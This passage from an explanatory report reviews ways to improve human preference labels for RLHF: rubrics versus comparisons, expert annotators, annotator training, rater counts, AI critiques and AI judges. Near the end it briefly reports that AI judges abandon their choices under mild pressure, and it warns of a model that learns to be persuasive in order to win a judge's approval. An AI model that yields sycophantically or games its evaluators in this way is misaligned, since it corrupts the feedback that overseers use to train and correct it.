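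GPT-3 often ignored what users asked, and annotators can easily recognise an answer that follows the request. InstructGPT's success is reassuring about comparisons of that kind, but it provides less evidence about pairs in which both answers are fluent and one contains a subtle error. People also judged the improvement, and if they shared the annotators' liking for confident or agreeable answers, their approval would not reveal that bias. Tests of reward models on held-out labels have the same problem, because a model that has learned the annotators' bias will score well when those annotators, or others like them, supply the labels.

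## Changes to the task that have been tested

If held-out labels share the annotators' bias, researchers can't use them to tell whether a change to the task has improved the annotators' labels. They need a standard that doesn't depend on those labels, and have to build one if no answer key exists.

### Comparing outputs or scoring them by rubric

*JudgmentBench* tested whether experts judge better by comparing outputs or by scoring them against a rubric. Fifty-one practising lawyers judged AI answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. These tasks have no answer key, so the researchers created the quality order themselves by prompting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write each answer at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level of depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three answers in pairs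 or scored each one on criteria that legal experts had written for that task.

| | Comparing | Scoring by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| Cost of that time at $125 an hour | $4.00 | $9.85 |

(The researchers valued most of the lawyers' time at $125 an hour, and that of lawyers at large firms at $1,000.)

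The large difference between the two correlations comes from pooling comparisons. Each task had about 17 comparisons for every pair of quality levels. If the comparisons are independent, the majority of 17 is right 93% of the time when each comparison has a 66.9% chance of being right, and 64% of the time when that chance is 54.2%. A developer who collects one label per pair should expect a gain closer to the 13 percentage points in the second row.

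The rubrics may have been part of the problem, and a different rubric might have done better. When the researchers compared the scores of better and worse outputs on each criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better output usually scored higher. So the lawyers may have applied the criteria correctly, but the criteria may have measured things that the prompts had not varied.

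Length is a more serious complication, because the better output was nearly always the longer one. When 12 of the lawyers judged pairs again with a new, longer version of the weaker output, they chose the excellent one 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. The researchers split the original advantage into a part due to length (L) and a remainder (Q):

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

This gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so the lawyers would pick the excellent output 57% of the time if both were equally long. The estimate for Q is rough (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 13.2 points) and assumes that the new version differed only in length. Nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of comparing would remain. The researchers accept that some of the time saved may also come from shortcuts such as favouring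 the longer output.

The saving also depends on how many outputs a developer wants to rank. Ranking three outputs takes three scores or three comparisons. Ranking ten takes ten scores, or about 47 minutes, while comparing every pair takes the lawyers 45 comparisons, or about 86 minutes.

Rubrics can help annotators find one dangerous sentence in an otherwise excellent answer. This trial could not measure that advantage because all six qualities rose and fell together in the outputs the lawyers judged. On the warfarin question, an annotator checking the criterion "does not advise a double dose" looks for exactly the sentence that a quick comparison can miss. The criterion also leaves a record of why an answer lost, which a preference label doesn't.

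### Comparing or giving a single rating

The lawyers' results do not show that comparing is quicker than giving one score, because a rubric with many criteria takes longer than either. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly on a simpler task. Eight people judged how well captions described images. They rated ten captions from 1 to 5, then chose the better match in ten pairs where the captions described different images and ten where they described the same image.

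| Task | Agreement between two people | Kappa | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one caption | 85% | 0.69 | 10.16 seconds |
| Comparing across images | 95% | 0.85 | 9.45 seconds |
| Comparing captions for one image | 90% | 0.78 | 9.52 seconds |

(The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons and left out ties, so that all three rows measure the same thing.)

The comparisons across images were easy, because earlier raters had scored the two items 2.57 points apart on average. The comparisons between captions for a single image were a fairer test, because those captions differed by only 1.16 points, slightly less than the average gap of 1.39 between any two rated captions. Agreement was still higher than for ratings, but with eight people and ten items, this is suggestive at best.

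Asking people to compare captions instead of rating them saved almost no time. Only four of the eight people were faster at choosing between two captions for an image than at rating one. Minni and colleagues explain that a comparison requires twice as much reading, which took up much of the ten seconds spent on a judgment. They cite a related study of paintings, where people needed 27 seconds for a rating and 10 for a comparison. Comparing two five-paragraph answers is more like comparing captions than paintings, since reading takes up most of the time.

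The choice of format also affects which answer wins. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for the same 500 pairs of answers, allowing ties in both. The verdicts from the two formats matched on only 40.6% of pairs (a kappa of about 0.11).

Most of the mismatches were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner in 45% of pairs. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs and the same winner in 27.3%, so they agreed about two-thirds of the time when both produced a winner. Some of the conflict is also ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie.

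The format of the test also affected the measured improvement. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. When people compared the results with a reference model's answers, the comparison-trained system gained 11.2 percentage points over the untrained one and the rating-trained system gained 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. These models are long out of date, but a developer who switches to comparisons and then checks the result with comparisons may still overestimate the improvement.

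### Hiring experts

Expertise makes a large difference to which questions people can answer. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. The participants were answering questions rather than judging a model's answers, but someone who cannot find the right answer in that time is unlikely to recognise it when given only a minute.

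However, a lawyer at $125 an hour costs about as much as eight of the American data workers whose median pay was $15. If lay annotators are each right 60% of the time, the majority vote of nine independent annotators is right 73% of the time, so an expert has to be more accurate than that to be worth hiring at these prices. On pairs that mislead most lay annotators, an expert is better value at almost any price.

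Expertise does not guarantee good labels. Lawyers with a median of ten years' experience still missed the intended order in a third of single comparisons. Comparing outputs worked better than scoring them by rubric at every level of experience, though the advantage was smallest among the most senior lawyers. Doctoral students who checked research reports in their own fields also missed many planted errors. Experts are probably most useful for judging items that depend on a fact they already know, such as the dose of warfarin.

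### Training annotators to judge in a set way

A cheaper option is to train the annotators a developer already has. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the formula an algorithm would use to interpret them. Their participants compared delivery routes rather than chatbot answers. After learning how many points each event was worth, they watched a vehicle take two short routes on a grid and said which they preferred.

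The researchers taught two rules. One was to add up the points earned on the route shown, and the other was to judge how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available, a shortfall they call regret. The rules can conflict, because a vehicle may collect more points in the short run by driving away from its destination.

People who had learned a rule followed it significantly more closely than an untrained group when they judged the same game they had trained on. Each group had ten people, and each person judged 50 pairs. But the choices of the people trained to add up points led to a comparatively poor reward function. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the rule, which can leave the true rewards undetermined. Annotators can therefore follow instructions well and still supply poor training data if the instructions are wrong.

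The researchers then trained new groups on the delivery game and had them judge a different game, with a spaceship and new point values. People who had learned to add up points still did so, but those who had learned the regret rule followed it no more closely than the untrained group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a demanding calculation and then a new game overloaded the regret group, whose members reported more trouble concentrating and applying the rule.

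Load may not be the only reason the benefit was smaller, since untrained people already judged largely by the quality of decisions, which left less room for improvement. Some benefit remained, as the trained group's choices still produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the untrained group's. The result is still a reason to be wary of long guidelines, because an annotator who has to work through a complicated procedure for each item has less attention left for the item.

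Changing the question takes almost no effort. In another experiment with nine people per group, some saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", and their choices showed a small but statistically significant shift towards adding up points. A question about better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly moved people towards another. A developer who rewords a question should test the new wording before using it on thousands of pairs.

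No one in these experiments judged long texts, so it remains untested whether the same training would teach annotators to check a dose before considering tone. Training makes sense if annotators are standing in for the designers, which Coyne calls extension. If the developer instead wants to learn what the public prefers, teaching annotators a rule replaces the evidence the developer set out to collect.

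### How many people should judge each item

A developer with money for 1,000 labels can have 1,000 items judged once or 100 items judged ten times. Researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this trade-off for tests that compare AI models. They found that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few to make the result repeatable when people disagree. About 1,000 ratings in total were often enough, but this usually required more than ten raters per item.

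The best split between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended on the measure. Covering more items is usually better for measuring only whether a model matches the majority's answer, but more raters per item are worth having fewer items when measuring whether it reproduces the spread of people's answers.

Simple probability shows why. Suppose that 70% of people would prefer answer B and 30% answer A.

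| Raters per item | Chance that all agree | Chance that the majority picks B | Items covered by 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 78% | 333 |
| 5 | 17% | 84% | 200 |
| 11 | 2% | 92% | 90 |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 98% | 40 |

When 30% of people disagree with the majority about an item, three raters will still all agree more than a third of the time, and the developer won't learn of the disagreement. This matters most for normative questions, where the share of people who disagree may be the finding. The case for extra raters is weaker when training a reward model, which can learn from many pairs with one label each. The Google and Rochester study did not test that use. Extra raters also cannot remove a bias that they all share.

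A compromise is to pay for more labels only where people disagree. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this in *PrivacyAlign* for a dataset about AI agents that send emails and other messages on a user's behalf. Annotators compared two drafts and marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something the recipient needed. Each training item had at least two annotators and each test item at least three, and the researchers asked more people when there was no clear majority. The averages were only 2.47 annotators per training item and 3.35 per test item. However, if annotators split 70/30 on an item, two of them would still agree 58% of the time, and no third person would be asked.

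### Critiques and suggestions from AI

An AI system can read two long answers in seconds, so it could point out what a hurried annotator is likely to miss. OpenAI tested this in 2022 by training models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. In 2024 the company extended the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time.

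CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This arrangement suits human limits because checking one suspect line is much easier than searching a whole program. The doctoral students, similarly, recognised nearly all the planted errors once someone pointed them out. A critique of the warfarin answer could let an annotator check one sentence instead of searching ten paragraphs.

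Suggesting the answer is riskier than pointing to a possible error. In a 2025 experiment by Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 judgments on subjective questions, some with a language model's suggested label on the screen. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's answers. Language models tested against these assisted labels appeared more accurate than when tested against labels from people working alone.

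AI suggestions can make a majority vote less accurate even when they make each annotator more accurate. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time on their own, the AI is right 80% of the time, and annotators adopt its suggestion in half of all cases. Each annotator's accuracy rises to 75%, and annotators agree with each other more often. But the accuracy of a five-person majority vote falls from 84% to 83%, because all five now tend to be wrong on the same items. When the suggestion is wrong, the majority is right only 24% of the time.

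### Giving help after the first answer

Tamber and colleagues tried to give annotators AI help without anchoring their judgments. Annotators first marked leaks and omissions in two drafts, chose the draft they preferred and explained why. They then saw an AI-written comparison, which listed the information in each draft and what appeared in only one. It included no judgment about whether anything was private or relevant. Annotators could then revise their answers.

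In the published example, a healthcare worker's AI agent emails a school about a boy's eye test. The comparison showed that both drafts mentioned the family's money troubles and that one also copied in the school nurse, which a tired reader could easily overlook.

Every annotator in the trial saw the comparison, so the results cannot show how much it improved the labels. Even a neutral list influences annotators somewhat by drawing their attention to whatever it includes. With this design, however, a developer who stores both the first and the revised answer can count how often the comparison changed a label and have an expert check whether the changes were improvements.

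To reduce strain, the researchers also simplified the instructions and cut the workload after small pilot studies, so that each person judged only six items. Annotators saw a warning if their answers contradicted each other or if they tried to save an item in under 90 seconds. Explanations had to be at least 12 words long, and the pay was £10 an hour. With these changes, agreement (kappa) was 0.61 for preferences and 0.56 for leaks.

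Agreement on omissions was much lower, with a kappa of 0.12, partly because annotators marked few of them. The researchers had also made the task manageable by leaving out the long record of what the agent had looked up, so annotators could usually notice a missing fact only if the other draft included it.

### Ties, repeats and doubtful labels

Some remedies don't change how annotators judge outputs, but improve what the developer records or how the developer uses it. The simplest is a "no preference" button, which annotators often use when they have it. Bansal and colleagues' annotators called 30.9% of comparisons a tie, close to the share of neutral answers that He and colleagues found for helpfulness.

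The benefit depends on how the developer treats ties. In the earlier case, 38% of annotators prefer answer A and the other 62% have no preference, so a forced choice gives A 69% of the labels and a lead of 0.8. Suppose the 62% mark a tie instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method counts each tie as half a vote for each answer, which gives A the same share and lead, but with less random variation. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties before training their comparison-based reward model. In this case, that would leave only votes for A, and the formula would put no limit on A's lead.

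Neither treatment suits every purpose, but annotators' records now distinguish a weak preference from no preference. A developer could send the tied pairs to experts or leave them out of training on contested subjects. However, some annotators press the tie button out of habit, and others may press it to avoid reading the outputs.

Showing annotators the same item twice measures how consistently they choose. A developer with 100,000 labels can repeat 1,000 of them for 1% more money and estimate the rate of consistent answers to within about 3 percentage points. The 75 repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could estimate it only to within about 11 points. Repeats should come days later and look like any other item, so that annotators don't just remember their first choice.

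Using repeats to filter individual labels costs far more, because the developer has to pay for two labels on every pair. If annotators have a real preference on 60% of pairs and guess on the rest, they will give the same answer twice on 80% of pairs. Keeping only those pairs raises the share of real preferences from 60% to 75%, but discards a fifth of the data. The filter also misses any mistake that an annotator makes both times.

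*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* takes a different approach and lowers the weight of labels that look biased. The Bradley-Terry formula can include a factor k for how closely a choice follows the difference in scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(rA − rB)))

A k of 1 gives the usual formula, and a k near 0 treats the choice as almost a coin toss. Lowering k helps only if the developer does it for the right labels, because if k is lowered for every label, the fitted score differences grow to compensate.

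In the fluency example, B's true lead is 0.3, but hurried annotators choose it only 45% of the time. If half the labels come from careful annotators and half from hurried ones, and all count equally, B's fitted lead shrinks to 0.05. Setting k to 0.2 for the hurried labels raises it to 0.25. But if the developer mistakenly applies that setting to the careful labels instead, B ends up 0.13 behind. The method therefore needs a reliable way to recognise bias, and a preference label alone gives very little evidence of it. Response times, the position of the answers on the screen and differences in length would all help to identify it.

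### Replacing annotators with AI judges

AI judges do not get tired, and they can read ten paragraphs in full for a fraction of a lawyer's fee. But they share some of people's difficulties. In *JudgmentBench*, all eight AI judges matched the intended order more often when comparing outputs than when scoring them by rubric. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one in 69 of 100 trials, about as often as the lawyers matched the intended order. However, its ranking of the quality levels within a task agreed only loosely with the lawyers' ranking (an average rank correlation of 0.375 for comparisons). A smaller version of the same model reached 0.611, so a more capable judge does not always agree more closely with experts.

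Wu found another weakness when he tested fifteen AI judges as possible replacements for annotators. They often abandoned a choice under mild pressure. No one argues with a judge that only labels pairs, but the answers it reads may include forceful claims that they are correct, and a judge that yields easily is a poor defence against a model that has learned to be persuasive.

AI judges also disagree with one another when the question is normative. Tamber and colleagues asked four of them whether new messages leaked private information, and the average kappa between pairs of judges was 0.47. It rose to 0.71 when the judges could read what people had said about two other drafts for the same situation. For judgments about omissions, the average kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.44.

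Higher agreement could simply mean that the judges copied the same annotators, so the researchers also compared the judges' labels with their own careful labels for 60 drafts. For leaks, the judges' average kappa with the researchers' labels was 0.45 without human annotations and 0.54 when they saw annotations of the other draft in the pair. The crowd workers' majority label scored 0.62, and the best judge, GPT-5.5, reached 0.59 without annotations. The sample is small, though, and the comparison labels are the researchers' own judgments.

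The annotators' comments also helped in training. Tamber and colleagues trained three small models in two ways. In one, the reward model was trained on the annotators' preferences and leak labels, as in ordinary RLHF. In the other, an untrained AI judge scored each new message after being given the annotators' labels and written explanations for that situation. The table shows how often the models, after training, wrote a message that leaked no information and omitted nothing important.

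| Model | Before training | Trained reward model | AI judge that reads the annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

An untrained judge without the annotations made the models worse. The comparison between the last two columns is not quite fair, because the reward model never learned from the labels for omissions. The AI systems that graded the results had also read human annotations of the test situations, so they may have favoured models trained in a similar way. Even so, about 2,800 annotations were enough to guide the training, and the explanations gave the judge information that a choice between A and B would not have recorded.

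With an AI judge, people supply the standard and check how well the AI applies it, instead of labelling every pair. The lawyers' study still needed legal experts to write the criteria and an attorney with over 30 years' experience to decide whether the differences in quality were realistic. Someone also has to label a sample independently, or the developer cannot know whether the AI's judgments are correct or only consistent. For a drug dose, that person should be a pharmacist with time to look it up.

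On normative questions, people's answers are part of the standard. Whether an email about a boy's eyesight should mention his mother's lost job depends on what people in that situation expect of one another. An AI judge can predict those expectations, but its predictions need checking against real people, whose views may change. In the pills question, once a developer has decided that a chatbot should first ask what the mother wants, an AI judge can apply that rule to a million answers. But if the developer has promised to let the public decide, it still has to hold the vote rather than rely on a prediction of the result.
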